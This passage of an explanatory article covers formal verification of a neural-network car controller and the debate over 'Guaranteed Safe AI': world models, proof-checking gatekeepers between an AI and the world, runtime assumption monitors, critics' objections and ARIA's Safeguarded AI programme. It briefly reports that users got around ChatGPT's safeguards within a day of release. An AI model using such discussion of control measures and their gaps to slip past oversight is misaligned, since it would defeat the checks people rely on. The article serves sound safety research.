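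Daggitt and colleagues concede that Vehicle and the prover could therefore give the same specification different meanings. They consider the risk low because the language is deliberately small and the compiler replaces general definitions with concrete ones before export. They have also proved in Agda that the translations for training and for the verifier are correct. The 2026 paper gives only a short pen-and-paper argument for the export to theorem provers, which assumes that the type checker and several other parts of the compiler work as intended.

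An error in the queries Vehicle generates for the verifier, or in the contract it exports, could lead to a false theorem about the car. A wrong loss function would not threaten the theorem, because it could only produce a worse network, which the verifier would then reject.

They also accept the limitation that the prover can't reason about the inside of the network, but they don't expect practical systems to need such reasoning.

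Proof certificates could shrink the trusted base further. In Isabelle/HOL, the contract is an assumption about an unknown function. If a verifier supplied a proof that Isabelle could check, the engineer could replace the unknown function with the actual network and remove the assumption. Daggitt and colleagues leave this for future work.

### What the joined theorem still assumes

Even if every program in the trusted base is correct, the theorem concerns the car described in the specification. The car on the road has to match it in several ways:

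| Assumption | For the car | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| World model | the position changes in discrete steps, by exactly the velocity plus the wind | the tyres slip on ice |
| Limits on disturbances | the wind shifts by at most 1 per step | a stronger gust |
| Limits on the sensor | each reading is within 0.25 of the true position | mud on the sensor |
| Preprocessing code | the software computes (s + 4)/8 and passes the new reading first | a programmer changes the range and forgets the specification |
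| Deployed network | the car runs the file that Vehicle checked, and rounding makes no important difference | an update installs a later version |

The hash helps only partly with the last of these. It links the theorem to a file on the engineer's computer, but someone still has to make sure the same file reaches the car.

### A gust of 1.5

Suppose the wind shifts by 1.5 in a single step. The invariant ensures that p + v + w is less than 2 in absolute value before the step, and the new position is this sum plus the shift. The proof can then show only that the position stays below 3.5, which doesn't rule out leaving the road, because the road ends at 3.

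The car may really leave the road. Take the hand-built controller with 1.2 added to its output, which the contract allows:

| Step | Shift | Error | Position p | Reading s | Output of f | Velocity v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | – | 3.45 | – | – | – |

If the car's position is still below 3 after the gust, the new reading is below 3.25 and the contract still applies. The rest of the induction step doesn't use the size of the shift, so the invariant holds again immediately. If the gust pushes the car off the road, the reading can exceed 3.25, where the contract allows any output, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the car will come back.

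The engineer can prepare for stronger gusts by making the contract stricter. The same induction works whenever:

```
gust + 3 * (sensor error) + (controller deviation) <= 3
```

With a gust of 1.5 and a sensor error of 0.25, the controller may deviate from s − 2s' by up to 0.75 instead of 1.25. The hand-built controller does not deviate and tolerates gusts of up to 2.25. A trained network that barely met the old contract would need retraining.

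No tool would warn the engineer that the original limit was too low. After the gust, the hash still matches, and the theorem is still true because it only covers drives on which the wind shifts by at most 1.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether such theorems could make powerful AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to supply a quantitative guarantee with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. For the car, the world model is the equations and the limits on wind and sensor, and the specification is that the car stays on the road.

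Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't establish safety against an adversary, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Developers and outside experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

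They anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their first answer is that the guarantee can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This can weaken a guarantee considerably. If the car's assumptions have a one in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, the theorem guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety over 10,000 steps.

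Their second answer is that an AI would need an accurate picture of the world to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, so accurate models must be possible. But a model inside such an AI would help only if people could extract and check it. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The car example supports this point, since the engineer can use the formula above to calculate exactly how much wind there can be before the proof no longer holds.

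Dalrymple and colleagues also want systems to monitor their assumptions while running and to switch to a backup when one fails. This is difficult for the car. The software can estimate the latest wind shift from three successive readings and the controller's last output, but sensor errors can make the estimate wrong by up to 1. A permitted shift of 1 can therefore produce an estimate of 2, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm has to ignore estimates up to 2. A gust of 1.5 produces an estimate between 0.5 and 2.5, so the monitor can easily miss it. Even if the monitor detects the gust, the wind has already moved the car.

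### The critics

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that engineers can obtain only estimates about the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used formal verification on part of its landing system to rule out errors in the design of the computing system. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proofs didn't address the rest. Dickson expects the most serious threats from AI to be much harder to model than a landing, because they involve human bodies and minds. He also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, which is the same problem as with the car's deployed file, but on a larger scale.

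In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes the related argument that a world model only moves the problem, since the developer then has to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, has far too many weights to verify.

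Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, agrees with the point about weights. He proposes a gatekeeper, a program between the AI and the world that lets an output through only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. Like the wrapper in the previous section, a gatekeeper works whatever the AI's weights are, but only if someone can write a specification that a program can check.

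The argument over DNA synthesis machines shows how much depends on that specification. Critics took one proposal to mean that such a machine would have to prove each DNA sequence harmless to humans, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far beyond present biology. Omohundro replies that the machine would only have to prove that the sequence is on a list approved by a biosafety board, which a program can check easily. However, the machine would then refuse every new sequence until the board had examined it, and the proof would be no better than the board's judgement.

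Martinez Suñe also disputes Dickson's claim that advocates promise failure rates of 0%, since the specification can instead put a limit on the probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but someone still has to justify the probabilities in the world model.

### True limits and useful limits

The most detailed reply is Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a proof can rely on a vague model that only limits a temperature to below 50, if the real temperature will stay below 50.

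The car's limit on the wind is a statement of this kind. It doesn't predict the wind, and the engineer can make it safer by raising it. But each increase leaves the controller less margin for error, and above 2.25 even the hand-built controller can fail. If real gusts reached 3, a limit of 3 would hold, but the proof would be impossible.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that any limits are both true and useful for the systems that matter. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and complains that its advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is needed. Another commenter asks what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as capable of any behaviour within some set. If the set contains everything a person might do after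 reading a chatbot's advice, the proof fails because almost any advice could lead to harm. If the set is smaller, someone has to show that real people stay within it.

The proofs about the car and the drug doses rebut the charge of vaporware only for closed domains. Both proofs are complete, but Daggitt and colleagues call the car example a toy scenario.

### Where the dispute stood in 2026

The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. A second aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

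In November 2025, the programme cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI for writing models and proofs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dickson had also expected AI to help find proofs, but not to make modelling the world much easier until it was too late. Progress in finding proofs doesn't show whether Dickson was right about modelling.

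Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out the programme's new plan in May 2026. The plan moves £18 million to general tools for modelling and verification and starts with cybersecurity. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The critics' objections are weakest for software, because much of a program's environment is itself software with exact rules. There is also evidence that proofs help there. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable, but doesn't consider it a plan for AI safety in itself.

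Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools to help people examine these, and it lists Dickson's question about the machine in front of us among its open problems. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe the proof is about the system the company actually runs.
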